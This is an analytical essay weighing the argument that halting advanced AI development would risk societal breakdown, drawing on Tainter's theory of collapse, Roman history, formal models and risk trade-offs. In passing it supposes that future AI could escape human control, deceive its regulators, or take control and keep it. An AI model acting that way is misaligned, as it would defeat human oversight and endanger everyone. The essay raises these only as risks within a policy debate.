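# Would halting AI development risk societal breakdown?

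## What the argument says and what would count as a halt or a collapse

Since 2023, some researchers and campaigners have asked governments to stop or suspend the development of more capable AI. They fear that AI well beyond today's systems could escape human control and kill everyone, or leave people alive with no say over their future. The Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in an open letter in 2023. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms.

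"Advanced AI" means AI well beyond the systems in public use in late 2026, including superintelligence, which would far outdo people at nearly all intellectual work. A halt is an enforced stop to building more capable AI. The systems people already use could stay on.

Many objections to a halt concern whether it could work. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427* (2026), complained that public debate has mostly been stuck on one of these, the false claim that a pause has to be unilateral. Another objection would apply even if every country signed and nobody cheated. On this view, modern societies depend on a steady supply of solutions to new problems, human effort is yielding fewer of them, and only advanced AI can make up the shortfall, so a halt would risk a breakdown of society. If anything, this objection is stronger the better the halt works, because a ban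 with gaps would still allow some advanced AI.

The theory of collapse behind this argument comes from archaeology, mainly from Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). Tainter argued that societies become prone to collapse as further complexity brings diminishing returns.

### The argument in six premises

In this theory, a society's complexity is the number of specialised roles, institutions, rules and technologies it has, and the ties among them.

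1. Societies solve problems by adding complexity.
2. The returns on complexity fall: each further addition brings less benefit than the one before.
3. Without advanced AI, nothing else will restore those returns in time.
4. Advanced AI would restore them.
5. A halt would therefore raise the chance of collapse.
6. That added chance of collapse outweighs the AI risk that the halt avoids.

The two premises about complexity are Tainter's. An anonymous reader's review in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* summarizes his theory as the claim that collapse is a society's response to declining marginal returns on its investment in complexity. (The marginal return is what the latest unit of effort brings in, as opposed to the average over all units.) But someone can agree with Tainter without wanting more AI. The indi.ca blog post *How AI Is A Sign Of Collapse* quotes his thesis with approval but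 argues that AI, like self-checkout and reusable rockets, only adds complication to existing technology and makes civilization more fragile. A reader persuaded by that post would keep premises (1) and (2) and reject (4), the claim that advanced AI would help.

Someone can also believe that a halt would raise the chance of collapse without relying on Tainter. Alexander wrote in 2023, in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, that if humanity never gets AI he expects the future to be "short and grim". He worries most about synthetic biology, followed by economic and technological stagnation, rising totalitarianism, falling fertility and decaying institutions. Some of this resembles falling returns on complexity, but an engineered plague could wreck a society whose returns on complexity were not falling. Refuting Tainter would therefore weaken the argument but not defeat it.

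The chain also has a gap, because falling returns are not yet collapse. A society whose new efforts achieve nothing might stay as it is for a very long time, with the same hospitals and power stations. To get from falling returns to a breakdown, the argument must also assume that standing still is impossible, either because the existing complexity takes more and more resources to maintain, or because new problems (resistant diseases, poorer ores, a changing climate) keep arriving faster than people can solve them. The words "in time" in premise (3) stand in for this assumption.

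The first five premises, if true, establish that a halt has a drawback. Premise (6) is a comparison, and a person can accept the first five and still reject it. Suppose, for illustration, that a halt adds ten percentage points to the chance of collapse over the coming century and takes five points off the chance that AI kills everyone. Premise (5) is then true. Two people who accept these probabilities could still disagree about the halt: one who thinks the survivors of a collapse would probably rebuild may regard one extinction as far worse than two collapses and favor the halt, while one who thinks industrial civilization could not be rebuilt may see little difference between the two disasters and oppose it.

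Some people hold positions like this. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky writes, for himself and Soares, that it would be a "great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They still oppose rushing, because they think it would forfeit the benefits along with everything else. That passage is more about lost benefits than about breakdown. Alexander's position is closer to the argument. He thinks a future without AI is more dangerous than AI itself, but he is willing to consider some kinds of pause, because he thinks a short, carefully designed one could do a lot to make AI go well while adding little to the risk of social collapse. So for him, whether premise (6) is true depends on how long the halt lasts.

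### Stagnation, collapse, extinction and an unfulfilled future

A "grim" future without AI could mean at least four different outcomes, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

- Stagnation: growth and invention slow to near zero, with no loss of complexity. Example: people in 2100 live much as they did in 2030, and the courts and power grids still work.
- Collapse: a society rapidly loses much of its established complexity, though people may survive. Example: the Western Roman Empire gives way to a patchwork of smaller kingdoms.
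- Extinction: no human being is left alive. Example: a superintelligence with goals of its own kills everyone.
- A permanently unfulfilled future: people live on but never come near what they could have achieved. Example: a temporary ban on AI becomes permanent, and diseases that AI might have cured go on killing for thousands of years.

Tainter uses "collapse" only for a society that has held its level of complexity, or been growing towards it, for more than one or two generations, and then loses a substantial part of its political and social structure within a few decades. He excludes the Carolingian Empire because it did not meet the first condition, and describes it as an unsuccessful attempt at empire building. He calls a slower or milder loss weakness and decline. The signs of collapse include smaller differences in social rank, less specialised work, weaker central control, less exchange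 of goods and information, and smaller territories under any one government. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, an academic survey of explanations of collapse, still begins from this definition.

Some of the warnings are hard to classify by that standard. Alexander gives a single estimate of the chance that humanity ends up "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century without AI. When he wrote in 2023, Venezuela was far poorer than it had been, but one central government still ran the country, and it is doubtful that Tainter would have counted that as a collapse. Because the estimate doesn't separate extinction from impoverishment, it is very hard to compare with the risk of extinction from AI.

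UBC's *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* points out that if collapse is just the loss of hierarchy and governing structure, as Tainter defines it, then the break-up of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century was a collapse, and one that most people would celebrate. It proposes defining collapse instead as the loss of a society's collective capacity to meet its people's basic needs. In the argument against a halt, the collapse in premise (5) has to be Tainter's kind, because the premises leading up to it are about complexity. Premise (6) therefore needs a reason, beyond the definition, to think that losing complexity would be terrible for the people living through it. Such a reason is not hard to find in a world that feeds eight billion people through long supply chains.

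A claim of extinction also needs its own argument. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but have no lasting influence over where civilization goes. They note that human populations are scattered and live in very different circumstances, so even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically kill everyone. An argument for extinction therefore has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. They apply this test to AI, but it applies equally to the claim that a world without AI ends in extinction.

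Their third category also shows that a permanently unfulfilled future could result from an AI that takes control and keeps it, as well as from a ban that nobody ever lifts.

### Which kinds of halt the argument bears on

Alexander's 2023 piece summarised a debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about pausing it. He found four proposals besides not pausing.

A simple pause stops the training of the largest new models for a fixed period, such as the six months in the open letter. Alexander found hardly anyone who thought this was the best option, since companies would need about that long to prepare their next models anyway. A surgical pause is also short, but its advocates would save it for just before AI becomes dangerous, when safety researchers would have the most advanced models to study. They would end it before less careful rivals caught up, so if the leading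 developers were two years ahead, the pause would last slightly under two years. A regulatory pause lasts until governments have built the institutions to manage AI. David Manheim, one of the debaters, wanted an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration that would fast-track small systems and closely scrutinize the most capable ones. A total stop has no planned end. It appeals to people who expect advanced AI to deceive its regulators, or to be too dangerous even to test.

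Alexander thinks the troubles he fears would take a few generations to reach crisis level. If he is right, the argument from breakdown has almost no bearing on a simple or a surgical pause. Six months or two years is also negligible on the timescale of Tainter's theory. The argument applies to a total stop that lasts several decades or more.

Regulatory pauses fall somewhere in between, because nobody knows in advance how long one will last. Alexander compares them to American nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in 1975 with no mandate to end the building of reactors, yet for nearly half a century hardly any newly proposed reactor went on to produce electricity. Matthew Barnett, another of the debaters, pointed to the moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which began as a temporary measure and became a permanent treaty. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the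 philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) includes a brief moratorium that "calcifies" into a ban among the ways a pause could go wrong. The argument therefore applies to shorter pauses only because they might turn into long ones, and anyone who uses it against them has to defend that claim as well.

Alexander himself found it hard to picture a total stop lasting more than a few years, though he allowed that one might delay advanced AI by a few decades. Other countries could continue development, and cheaper hardware and better training methods would eventually make advanced AI possible on an ordinary laptop. This offers some reassurance to anyone worried about breakdown, because such a temporary ban could not deprive a society of solutions for generations.

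A halt would also leave much AI in place. The forum post *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* claims that stopping AI would be like halting technology itself, because it would shut off the source of nearly all growth. One commenter replied that if AI froze at its 2027 level, economic growth would still accelerate to comfortably more than 5 percent a year as people adapted existing systems to robotics and other uses. That is one person's forecast, but it shows how strong premise (3) is, since the premise asserts that even full use of existing AI would not be enough.

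### Background risk and transition risk

Bostrom uses the example of a patient with severe heart disease to explain two kinds of danger that behave differently over time. Without treatment, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and the total risk grows as the days pass. An operation carries a much larger chance of death all at once, but a patient who survives it can expect to live many more years.

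Background risk, which corresponds to the untreated disease, is the yearly chance of breakdown or extinction from causes that advanced AI might remove, such as engineered pandemics or, if Tainter's theory applies, the rising burden of complexity. Bostrom also includes ordinary deaths from ageing and illness here in his calculations. These deaths are a real harm of delay, but they do not threaten society as such, so a case for haste based on them is separate from the case about breakdown.

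Transition risk, which corresponds to the operation, is the one-off chance that the arrival of advanced AI ends in catastrophe. Research and preparation can reduce this risk, and safety progress is the yearly rate at which they do so.

Background risk accumulates, so the length of a halt matters a great deal. If the risk were 0.5 percent a year (an invented figure) and advanced AI would have removed all of it, a two-year pause would expose humanity to about a 1 percent chance of disaster, and a fifty-year halt to about 22 percent. A constant rate may understate the risk of a halt, since Bostrom expects the danger from technologies other than AI to grow.

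The benefit of a halt also depends on its length. Only a permanent halt avoids all of the transition risk. After a temporary halt, people still have to go through the transition, and they gain only the safety progress made in the meantime. If the risk falls from 10 percent to 6 percent during the halt, the halt has avoided only 4 percentage points of risk. A temporary halt could even do harm, because if chips keep improving while training is paused, capability may jump suddenly when the pause ends. Alexander and Bostrom both regard such a jump as more dangerous than steady progress.

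The case for a temporary delay depends on how fast research can reduce the transition risk, as well as on how large that risk is. A large risk that no amount of research can shrink gives little reason to wait, while a moderate one that is falling fast may justify a few years. The forum post *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* gives the usual rule of thumb, which considers only size: delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all the others combined, and to raise it if not. That is a fair first guess, but it also covers only existential risks, and a collapse from which people recover would not count as one.

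The dispute over premises (1) to (5) is mostly about facts. People disagree about whether Tainter's mechanism explains why past societies collapsed, and about how their people fared afterwards. They also disagree about whether modern societies are heading for a collapse that only advanced AI could prevent, and whether advanced AI would lighten the burden of complexity or add to it. Other disputed questions are how much a halt would take away and how long it could last. Premise (6), the choice between the risk of waiting and the risk of going ahead, depends on all of these questions and on how much worse extinction is than collapse.

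## How Tainter explains the collapse of complex societies

Societies that collapsed after an invasion, a drought or an epidemic had usually survived such events before, as Roman points out in his survey of theories. Minoan Crete had survived earthquakes, for example, and Rome had survived barbarian attacks on its frontier. Tainter therefore looked for what makes a society less able than before to survive such events, whereas most explanations attribute collapse to the events themselves. In an interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, he said the idea came to him in 1983, while he was reading ecologists who explained how animals forage in terms of costs and benefits. He realised that the same reasoning might apply to whole societies.

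### Why each solution costs more than the last

The argument against a halt relies on two premises from Tainter: societies solve problems by adding complexity, and the returns on added complexity fall. In his theory, the burden of complexity is ultimately the energy it requires. A society needs energy to keep running, and a more complex society needs more of it per person.

In Tainter's account, complexity normally grows as an addition in one part of a society forces additions in other parts. A village whose harvests keep failing, for example, might dig irrigation canals. Someone then has to share out the water and keep the canals clear, and the farmers have to feed whoever does this. The canals and the fuller granaries are worth seizing, so the village also needs guards, whom the farmers have to feed too.

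Part of the work of sustaining a complex society is organisation. On the podcast The Great Simplification, Tainter gave the example of the American landings in North Africa in 1942. The military shipped about 500,000 kinds of item but loaded them haphazardly, so the troops had to unload nearly everything to find anything. He calls such a system complicated but not complex. To make it complex, someone would have had to plan the loading so that the things the troops needed first were on top, and planning takes people and time. Before fossil fuels, nearly all such work relied on human muscle. He estimates that about 90 percent of people in past societies produced food, which left about a tenth for everything else.

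Returns fall because people sensibly try the easiest, most general solutions first. The economist Ester Boserup had noticed falling returns in farming, where more intensive methods produce more food per field but less per hour of work. Roman recounts that Tainter extended her observation to problem-solving of every kind. The reader's review in Astral Codex Ten quotes one of his examples, from Soviet schooling. The first two years of school raised a worker's skills by an average of 14.5 percent a year, the third year by 8 percent, and the fourth to sixth years by 4 or 5 percent each.

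Some of Tainter's other figures are less persuasive. He reports that between 1960 and 1973, crime in the United States rose by 258 percent and spending on law enforcement rose by 332 percent. Spending per crime therefore rose by about a fifth, which could as easily reflect higher wages and prices as falling returns.

A solution can also succeed without leaving anyone better off than before the problem arose. Suppose food production drops below about 2,000 calories per person per day, and new canals and officials bring it back up. People now eat what they ate before, but they also have to maintain the canals and support the officials.

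Tainter argues that societies keep adding complexity after it stops being worthwhile because new problems keep arriving, and because people in densely settled country can't scatter when food runs short, as foragers could. The reviewer in Astral Codex Ten considers this explanation the book's greatest flaw and assembles another from remarks scattered through the book. Some complexity is easy to give up, since a government can close a laboratory or abandon a province. Other complexity is harder to give up because people come to expect whatever benefits the state gives them, and every rule against tax avoidance leads to new ways of avoiding tax and then to more rules. The reviewer's explanation is more convincing, though it makes the problem partly political, and some governments may handle it better than others.

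### A toy model

The argument is easier to check with invented numbers. Let C be a society's complexity, measured by the resources needed to maintain it, and suppose it brings a benefit of 20√C. The surplus after maintenance is then 20√C − C.

| Complexity and its cost (C) | Benefit (20√C) | Surplus | Benefit from one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 75 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 1.00 |
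| 225 | 300 | 75 | 0.67 |
| 400 | 400 | 0 | 0.50 |

The last column is the marginal return, 10/√C. It falls from the first unit, but until C = 100 each added unit still brings in more than the 1 it costs, so the surplus grows to its peak of 100. After that, each unit brings in less than it costs, and by C = 400 the surplus is gone. So falling returns ruin a society only if it keeps adding complexity after the peak.

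Tainter's own curve has a different shape from the toy model's, in which the total benefit never falls. His benefits rise faster than the costs at first, then more slowly, and eventually fall because taxes have grown heavy enough to damage the farms that pay them. He thinks a society becomes increasingly vulnerable as soon as the marginal return starts to decline. That is too early by the arithmetic above, because the surplus may still be growing.

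### From falling returns to collapse

A society in this position can run out of reserves. Suppose dealing with an invasion takes 90 units of resources. At the peak, the society can cover this from its surplus of 100. At C = 225 its surplus is only 75, so it has to give up something else, and it enters the next crisis weaker. In a later paper, *Complexity, problem-solving, sustainability and resilience* (2014), Tainter makes the same point about resilience, which he thinks requires spare capacity for solving problems.

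Tainter thinks that once a society has used up its reserves, collapse is mostly a matter of time, because a large enough shock will eventually come. He therefore gives little weight to which shock it is. In *Excerpts from the Collapse of Complex Societies*, he argues that if Germanic tribes had not toppled Rome, Arabs, Mongols or Turks would have done so later. He notes that Rome withstood major defeats in its war with Hannibal in the late third century BC but was badly weakened by the battle of Hadrianople in 378 AD, where its losses were smaller relative to its size and wealth. The comparison is suggestive, but much besides the return on complexity changed in those six centuries.

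People may also stop wanting to belong to the society. In the table, a society at C = 225 has the same surplus as one at C = 25, so people in a province of the more complex society might reasonably question whether they benefit from the other 200 units of complexity. Tainter thinks peasants can seldom take effective political action without allies, but they can stop caring whether the government survives, and the merchants and nobles it also taxes may try to break away. The government then has less income but must spend more on winning people over or forcing them to obey. The loss of reserves makes this worse because it leads to higher taxes and poorer services, and the government loses the taxes of every province that leaves.

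In Tainter's account, collapse can be a sensible choice for many of the people involved. He describes it as an economizing process, and thinks it may be a clear disaster only for those who can't produce their own food. They are a small minority in a society of farmers, but nearly everyone in a rich country today.

### Rome

Tainter applied the theory in detail to three societies: the Western Roman Empire, the Maya of the southern lowlands, and the Chacoans of the American Southwest. None of them left the accounts needed for a numerical test, which he says is impossible. He asks only whether the theory helps make sense of each case. Rome is the best documented of the three.

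Rome's early conquests paid for themselves. In 167 BC the Romans seized the Macedonian king's treasury and could stop taxing themselves. The annexation of Pergamon in 130 BC doubled the state budget from 100 million to 200 million sesterces, and Pompey's conquest of Syria raised it to 340 million. Julius Caesar brought so much gold back from Gaul that its price fell by 36 percent.

Rome then ran out of good targets. Persia was too strong, and the lands beyond the German frontier would not have repaid the cost of conquest. Distance made new provinces hard to govern, especially inland, where carting wheat 480 kilometers doubled its price. Rome could loot a province only once but had to garrison it for centuries. Augustus, who ruled from 27 BC to 14 AD, gave up expansion. From then on the empire lived mostly on its yearly harvests, and its emperors were often short of money.

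They made up the difference by debasing the coinage, putting less silver into each coin so that the same amount of metal made more coins. Nero began the practice in 64 AD, and the silver content of the denarius averaged 92 percent under him. It fell to 85 percent under Trajan, 76 under Marcus Aurelius and 58 under Septimius Severus, who died in 211. Prices rose as a result, and so did the wage bill. A legionary earned 225 denarii a year under Augustus and 750 by 235. Tainter sees debasement as a way of taxing the future to pay for the present.

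The reign of Marcus Aurelius, from 161 to 180, is probably Tainter's best example of reserves running out. The previous emperor had left 675 million denarii in the treasury. An epidemic then killed up to a third of the people in some areas, and long wars against Germanic tribes used up the whole reserve. Marcus Aurelius had to auction imperial valuables, raise new taxes and debase the currency further.

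Between 235 and 284 the Roman Empire nearly fell apart in civil wars and invasions, under at least 27 recognised emperors. Diocletian and Constantine saved it by making it more complex. They enlarged the army from just over 300,000 before the crisis to between 500,000 and 600,000, and the civil service may have doubled. New laws tied farm workers to the land and sons to their fathers' occupations. One writer of the time complained that taxes had doubled between 324 and 364. In some provinces farmers abandoned between a third and a half of the arable land, in Tainter's view largely because poorer fields no longer yielded enough to cover the tax. The extra spending preserved the empire but brought in no new territory or plunder, and it weakened the farms that paid for it.

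Some of the population stopped wanting to belong to the Roman Empire. In 378, miners in the Balkans joined the Visigoths en masse, and some people in Gaul welcomed the invaders. In 476, barbarian troops whom the government could no longer pay deposed the last western emperor. The Germanic kingdoms that took over had cheaper administrations and armies, and according to Tainter, they were better at fighting off later invaders.

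Tainter's account is coherent, but its best data series, the silver content of Roman coins, has another possible explanation. In *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018) observe that Tainter's book never mentions the depletion of Rome's silver and gold mines in Spain. If the mines were running out, the emperors would have had less silver for their coins even without any rise in the cost of the army and court.

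The eastern half of the empire is awkward for the theory too, because it went through the same reforms and outlived the West by nearly a thousand years. Tainter replies that the East could better afford its complexity. In the later empire the West had about a third of the East's budget and more than twice the length of northern frontier to defend. That may well be right, but it leaves much of the explaining to wealth and geography. (Historians have other objections to his reading of the evidence.)

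### Offsets and the energy-complexity spiral

Rome sustained its complexity through conquest for two centuries. Conquest was an offset, meaning a new energy source, conquest or invention that raises the returns on complexity again for a time. Tainter mostly calls this an energy subsidy.

In the toy model, suppose an offset doubles the benefit, to 40√C. At C = 100, the surplus rises from 100 to 300. The surplus now peaks at C = 400, where it is 400. If the society grows to that size and then loses the offset, its benefit falls to 400, which only covers its cost and leaves no surplus. It was safer before the offset, when it had a surplus of 100 at C = 100. Even a permanent offset only delays the problem, because if the society keeps growing, say to C = 900, its surplus shrinks again, to 300. Tainter similarly concluded that territorial expansion gave ancient societies only a temporary respite,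 and that it meant a collapse, when it came, could affect a wider area and do more damage.

An offset can begin as an expensive solution that few people wanted. Tainter, drawing on the historian Richard Wilkinson, describes the Industrial Revolution as starting in response to scarcity. England's growing population cleared its forests for farmland, ran short of firewood and reluctantly turned to coal, which was dirty and harder to get. As the mines went deeper they flooded, and the need to pump them out led to the steam engine.

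On The Great Simplification, Tainter described what he calls the energy-complexity spiral. Surplus energy allows a society to become more complex, the added complexity requires still more energy, and the two rise together. He thinks the surplus rarely comes first. It did in the age of fossil fuels, and people who grew up in that age mistake it for normal. More often a problem comes first, and the society has to find the energy to deal with it. Each step looks small and manageable at the time, so people don't notice how much the steps require in total.

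Tainter (2011), in *Energy, complexity, and sustainability*, argues that problems are inevitable and that solving them compels societies to use more resources, so conservation will not be enough. He rejects the view that complexity is a luxury made possible by cheap energy, which would imply that people could choose to live with less of both. Tainter (1996), in *Complexity, problem solving, and sustainable societies*, argues that problem-solving systems eventually either need growing energy subsidies or collapse. Those who argue against halting AI present advanced AI as the next way to offset this growing demand for resources.

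The Byzantine Empire is the only society Tainter knows of that got off the spiral and survived. In the seventh century, Arab armies took about half of its territory and revenue. The government replaced most of its professional army with soldiers who farmed their own land, and people abandoned almost all the cities of Anatolia. Tainter says the Byzantines simplified because they had no choice, correcting The Great Simplification's host, who had described this as a planned soft landing. So societies don't always have to choose between more energy and collapse, though the Byzantine alternative is unappealing.

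### Why a state with strong rivals does not collapse alone

Tainter argues that falling returns lead to collapse only where there is a power vacuum. If a state weakens next to a strong neighbour, the neighbour takes over its land and people, who go on living under a government of roughly the same complexity. The Ottoman Empire shrank this way, province by province. Western Europe in the fifth century, by contrast, had no neighbour able to absorb it.

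When returns fall, states of similar strength cannot simplify, because the others would conquer any that did. Each has to keep up its army and administration whatever the expense, and in the end they may all be exhausted at about the same time. Tainter argues that this is why the Maya centers collapsed within decades of one another. He concludes that in a modern world full of complex states, no country could collapse on its own, and the next collapse would be global.

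The reviewer in Astral Codex Ten points out that Tainter published this just before the Soviet Union broke up. The Soviet Union had powerful rivals, but it fell apart in a few years without any of them absorbing it. Tainter's own signs of collapse include a reduction in the territory under one government. A defender could say that less complexity disappeared than the change in borders implies, because the successor states kept most of the old ministries, schools and power stations.

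Byzantium also complicates Tainter's claim that collapse requires a power vacuum. In 1988 he held that the eastern empire could not have collapsed, because its rivals would have expanded into the gap. By the time of his interview on The Great Simplification, he had studied the seventh century more closely and decided that it was a collapse. If so, a state can lose a great deal of complexity while a strong rival is taking half its land, and collapse seems to tend to happen in a power vacuum but not to require one.

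### Two formal models

According to Roman, Tainter doubts that quantitative models can capture the complexity of a society. Other researchers have built such models anyway. A simple model can show what someone has to assume for collapse to follow, though it can't establish why Rome fell.

Bardi and colleagues use system dynamics, a method that tracks stocks (quantities that build up or run down) and the flows between them. Their simplest version has two stocks, natural resources R and the economy E. Production turns resources into economy at a rate that depends on the size of both, and the economy wears out in proportion to its own size. With a and b as constants, this amounts to:

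dR/dt = −aRE

dE/dt = aRE − bE

The economy grows when R is above b/a and shrinks when R is below it. If the resources are nonrenewable, R can only fall, so a growing economy must eventually decline, whatever the constants.

The full version adds a stock for pollution and one for "bureaucracy", which includes the army, the court and the priests. Bureaucracy drains the economy but also multiplies production by (1 + bureaucracy). In most runs, this version declines faster than it grew, which is what Bardi and colleagues mean by collapse. When they plot production against the size of the bureaucracy, the line rises and then bends over, much like Tainter's curve. It then turns back along a lower path, so production is lower during the decline than it was when the bureaucracy was the same size during growth. They see similar behaviour when they plot the Roman state's income in coin against the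 size of its army, and in American whaling between 1820 and 1880.

Bardi and colleagues take these results as support for Tainter, but the support is weak. Production in the model fails to recover because the resources are gone, and the two-stock version, which has no separate bureaucracy, gives much the same curve. The results fit at least as well with the older idea that societies collapse when they use up what they live on. The whaling case certainly fits that idea, since the whalers ran short of whales. Bardi and colleagues also say that the decline is unavoidable unless people find new resources, which would be an offset.

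The second model has no resource depletion in it and is closer to Tainter's idea. Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, simulate a society of 400 family lines with random ties among them. All of them start as labourers. At each step a random number s, usually close to 1 but occasionally much lower, determines how much they can produce, and a low s represents a problem. Whenever energy per head falls short of what the society needs, it turns one well-connected labourer into an administrator. Administrators produce nothing themselves, but they make the labourers with ties to them more productive. Total energy is

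E = s(U + K^φ)

where U is the number of labourers without an administrator, K is the number who have one, and φ is a little more than 1. In the main example φ is 1.05, so 400 labourers with administrators would produce as much as about 540 without.

The first few administrators are well worth having. Later ones are mostly connected to labourers who already have an administrator, so each appointment adds little and takes a worker out of production. Output peaks and then falls, which leads to more shortages and more appointments, until everyone is an administrator and production stops.

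In this basic version, too, the rules make collapse almost inevitable. Bad draws keep occurring, each shortage adds an administrator, and administrators never go back to being workers. The few societies that survived had networks that happened to be split into disconnected pieces. Schunck and colleagues defend the rule that administrators never go back partly by citing Tainter's claim that societies rarely reduce their own complexity. But they assume that claim in the model, when it is the one that most needs testing.

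They then relax this assumption by letting every family line switch roles at random, with a small probability at each step. If at least one of the 400 lines switches per step on average, the typical society lasts a very long time. Slower switching can shorten its life, because at first it mainly creates more administrators. But a society counts as surviving as long as its output is above zero. In a run with a switching probability of 2 percent, slightly more than half of the society ended up as administrators, and it produced on average about half the energy it needed.

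A larger φ also helps the society last. If administrators raise the productivity of labour enough, the society can last until an exceptionally large shock, even with very little switching. Schunck and colleagues leave inventions and new sources of energy to future work, so their model includes neither as an offset.

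## The case that societies need advanced AI to avoid breakdown

The statistician I. J. Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Few later writers make the claim so bluntly, and those who come close differ in their reasons. Some think that the problems of modern societies are becoming too hard for people to solve. Others think that institutions stop working without economic growth, or that engineered diseases and political decay will ruin a world that never gets advanced AI. A further argument concerns a future that stays safe but achieves little, rather than one that breaks down. People often treat these reasons as one, although some of them conflict.

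### Problems that outgrow human minds

In *Ingenuity Theory*, an address to the Royal Society in London, the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon describes a race between the ingenuity a society requires and the ingenuity it can supply. He defines ingenuity as practical instructions, like recipes, for arranging things or people to reach a goal. Technical ingenuity produces laptops, and social ingenuity produces courts, markets and parliaments. He thinks the social kind matters more, because inventors have little reason to take risks without working markets to reward them. A society has an ingenuity gap when it requires more ingenuity than it can supply.

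Homer-Dixon argues that societies' need for ingenuity is soaring. Engineers improve a technology by adding parts to it, so a modern car is easier to drive than an old one but much harder to repair. The owner needs a specialist, who often needs another specialist. Networks have also become denser and faster, which lets failures spread, as the financial crisis of 1997–98 did. He says the supply of ingenuity is harder to raise because the human brain evolved for a simpler world, research gets more expensive as it goes deeper, and some problems are just difficult. Experts once expected commercial fusion power by the end of the twentieth century, but when Homer-Dixon gave his address it was still about fifty years away. Markets also often reward the wrong inventions, and powerful groups block reforms that would hurt them.

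At first, an ingenuity gap shows up mostly as inequality. Rich societies can install air conditioners for heat waves and build dams for droughts, while poor ones can't. He fears that the stresses could eventually combine to break up states and bring down the world's economic and political institutions.

Homer-Dixon wants more support for science, but his main advice is to slow the growth in the need for ingenuity by consuming less, loosening the ties among systems and keeping more backups. He doesn't conclude that anyone should build advanced AI. His theory becomes an argument against a halt only if people won't or can't slow that growth, and if AI would supply more ingenuity than it uses up. Also, two of his four limits on the supply of ingenuity, markets and politics, are not obviously shortages of intelligence. For example, he cites farm lobbies that blocked cuts to agricultural subsidies,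 and they presumably understood the proposal.

The biophysicist Carl Pabo, in *How Complexity Threatens the Social Contract*, describes a similar predicament he calls a complexity trap. New problems reach governments faster than they can solve the old ones, because the problems are too complex for human minds. He lists about forty for the United States alone, from healthcare costs to hypersonic weapons. He says the trap could get worse as citizens who see problems go unsolved lose confidence in elected governments, thoughtful people then avoid public office, demagogues gain ground, and governments become even less able to solve problems.

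The feedback is plausible, but the list is weak evidence that it has begun. The list leaves out problems that governments have solved, and several of its entries, such as inflation and unemployment, are very old. Pabo doesn't ask for advanced AI, and he includes the risks of AI in his list of problems. He wants leaders to admit the mismatch, funders to pay for work on it, and governments to use better methods of thinking, starting by monitoring the side effects of new technology more closely.

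Kyrtin Atreides (2023), in *The Human Governance Problem*, concludes that humanity needs advanced AI to avoid extinction. His argument is about cognitive bandwidth, roughly the amount of information a mind can take in and reason about. When a problem exceeds it, people fall back on mental shortcuts, which cause systematic errors. The American tariff schedule ran to 4,334 pages in 2022, and single bills in Congress often approach or exceed 1,000 pages. He argues that hiring consultants doesn't help because they have the same cognitive limits, and that new rules to correct for bias make the system even more complicated.

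He also has an answer to Homer-Dixon's advice to slow down and simplify. He thinks people can simplify a system effectively only while they still fully understand it. After that, they can't tell which parts are safe to remove, so the advice comes too late. An argument for needing AI depends most on this claim, which is too strong as stated. The Byzantines simplified their state in the seventh century, with terrible losses, even though probably no one in Constantinople fully understood the empire.

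His best-known example, the Colorado River, can also be read another way. Since 1922, the states of the American Southwest have allocated 15 million acre-feet of its water a year, which is more than the river carries on average. Atreides treats this as a system too complex for its managers, but the mismatch is simple arithmetic, and officials have known about it for decades. They can't agree on who should take less. A more intelligent adviser might find a better bargain, but the states would still have to accept it.

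Also, a halt would mainly stop a different kind of AI from the one Atreides wants. He wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with consciousness, feelings and free will. He thinks the large technology companies are the least likely to build it, and he blames their "tool AI", such as news feeds and search engines, for much of the present danger. His own lab was preparing the kind of system he recommends. Someone who accepted all of this could support a halt on the big companies' models, as long as it exempted labs like his.

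### The law of requisite variety

These writers all claim that a limited mind can't manage a sufficiently complicated world. W. Ross Ashby proved a precise version of this claim, the law of requisite variety, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on control in machines and living things.

Suppose an electricity grid can suffer 64 kinds of disturbance, its operators have 8 possible responses, and no response leads to the same outcome for two different disturbances. Each response can then produce a given outcome for at most one disturbance, so the 8 responses together can produce that outcome for at most 8 of the 64 disturbances. Whatever the operators choose, there will be at least 64 ÷ 8 = 8 different outcomes across the 64 disturbances. If only one outcome is acceptable, such as the lights staying on, they need 64 responses. In base-2 logarithms, 6 bits of disturbance minus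 3 bits of response leave at least 3 bits of variety in the outcome.

The operators can't do better than eight, and they may do much worse. The law doesn't depend on what the regulator is made of, so no new device can get around it. Ashby applies the law to politics and concludes that a dictator has only one man's power to regulate a country.

But a system often doesn't need a separate response to each disturbance. A tortoise's shell protects it from many kinds of blow without the tortoise doing anything. If each response on the grid gives the same outcome for 4 different disturbances, the minimum number of outcomes falls to 64 ÷ (8 × 4) = 2. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that can only move more or less at random, yet still finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment. The popular version of the law, that a controller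 must have as much variety as its surroundings, is false in general because it leaves out this passive protection, or buffering.

A society can reduce the number of outcomes by reducing disturbances, adding buffering, or finding more responses. Homer-Dixon's looser ties and extra backups are examples of the first two. Advanced AI would mainly provide more responses, and the law gives no reason to prefer that method.

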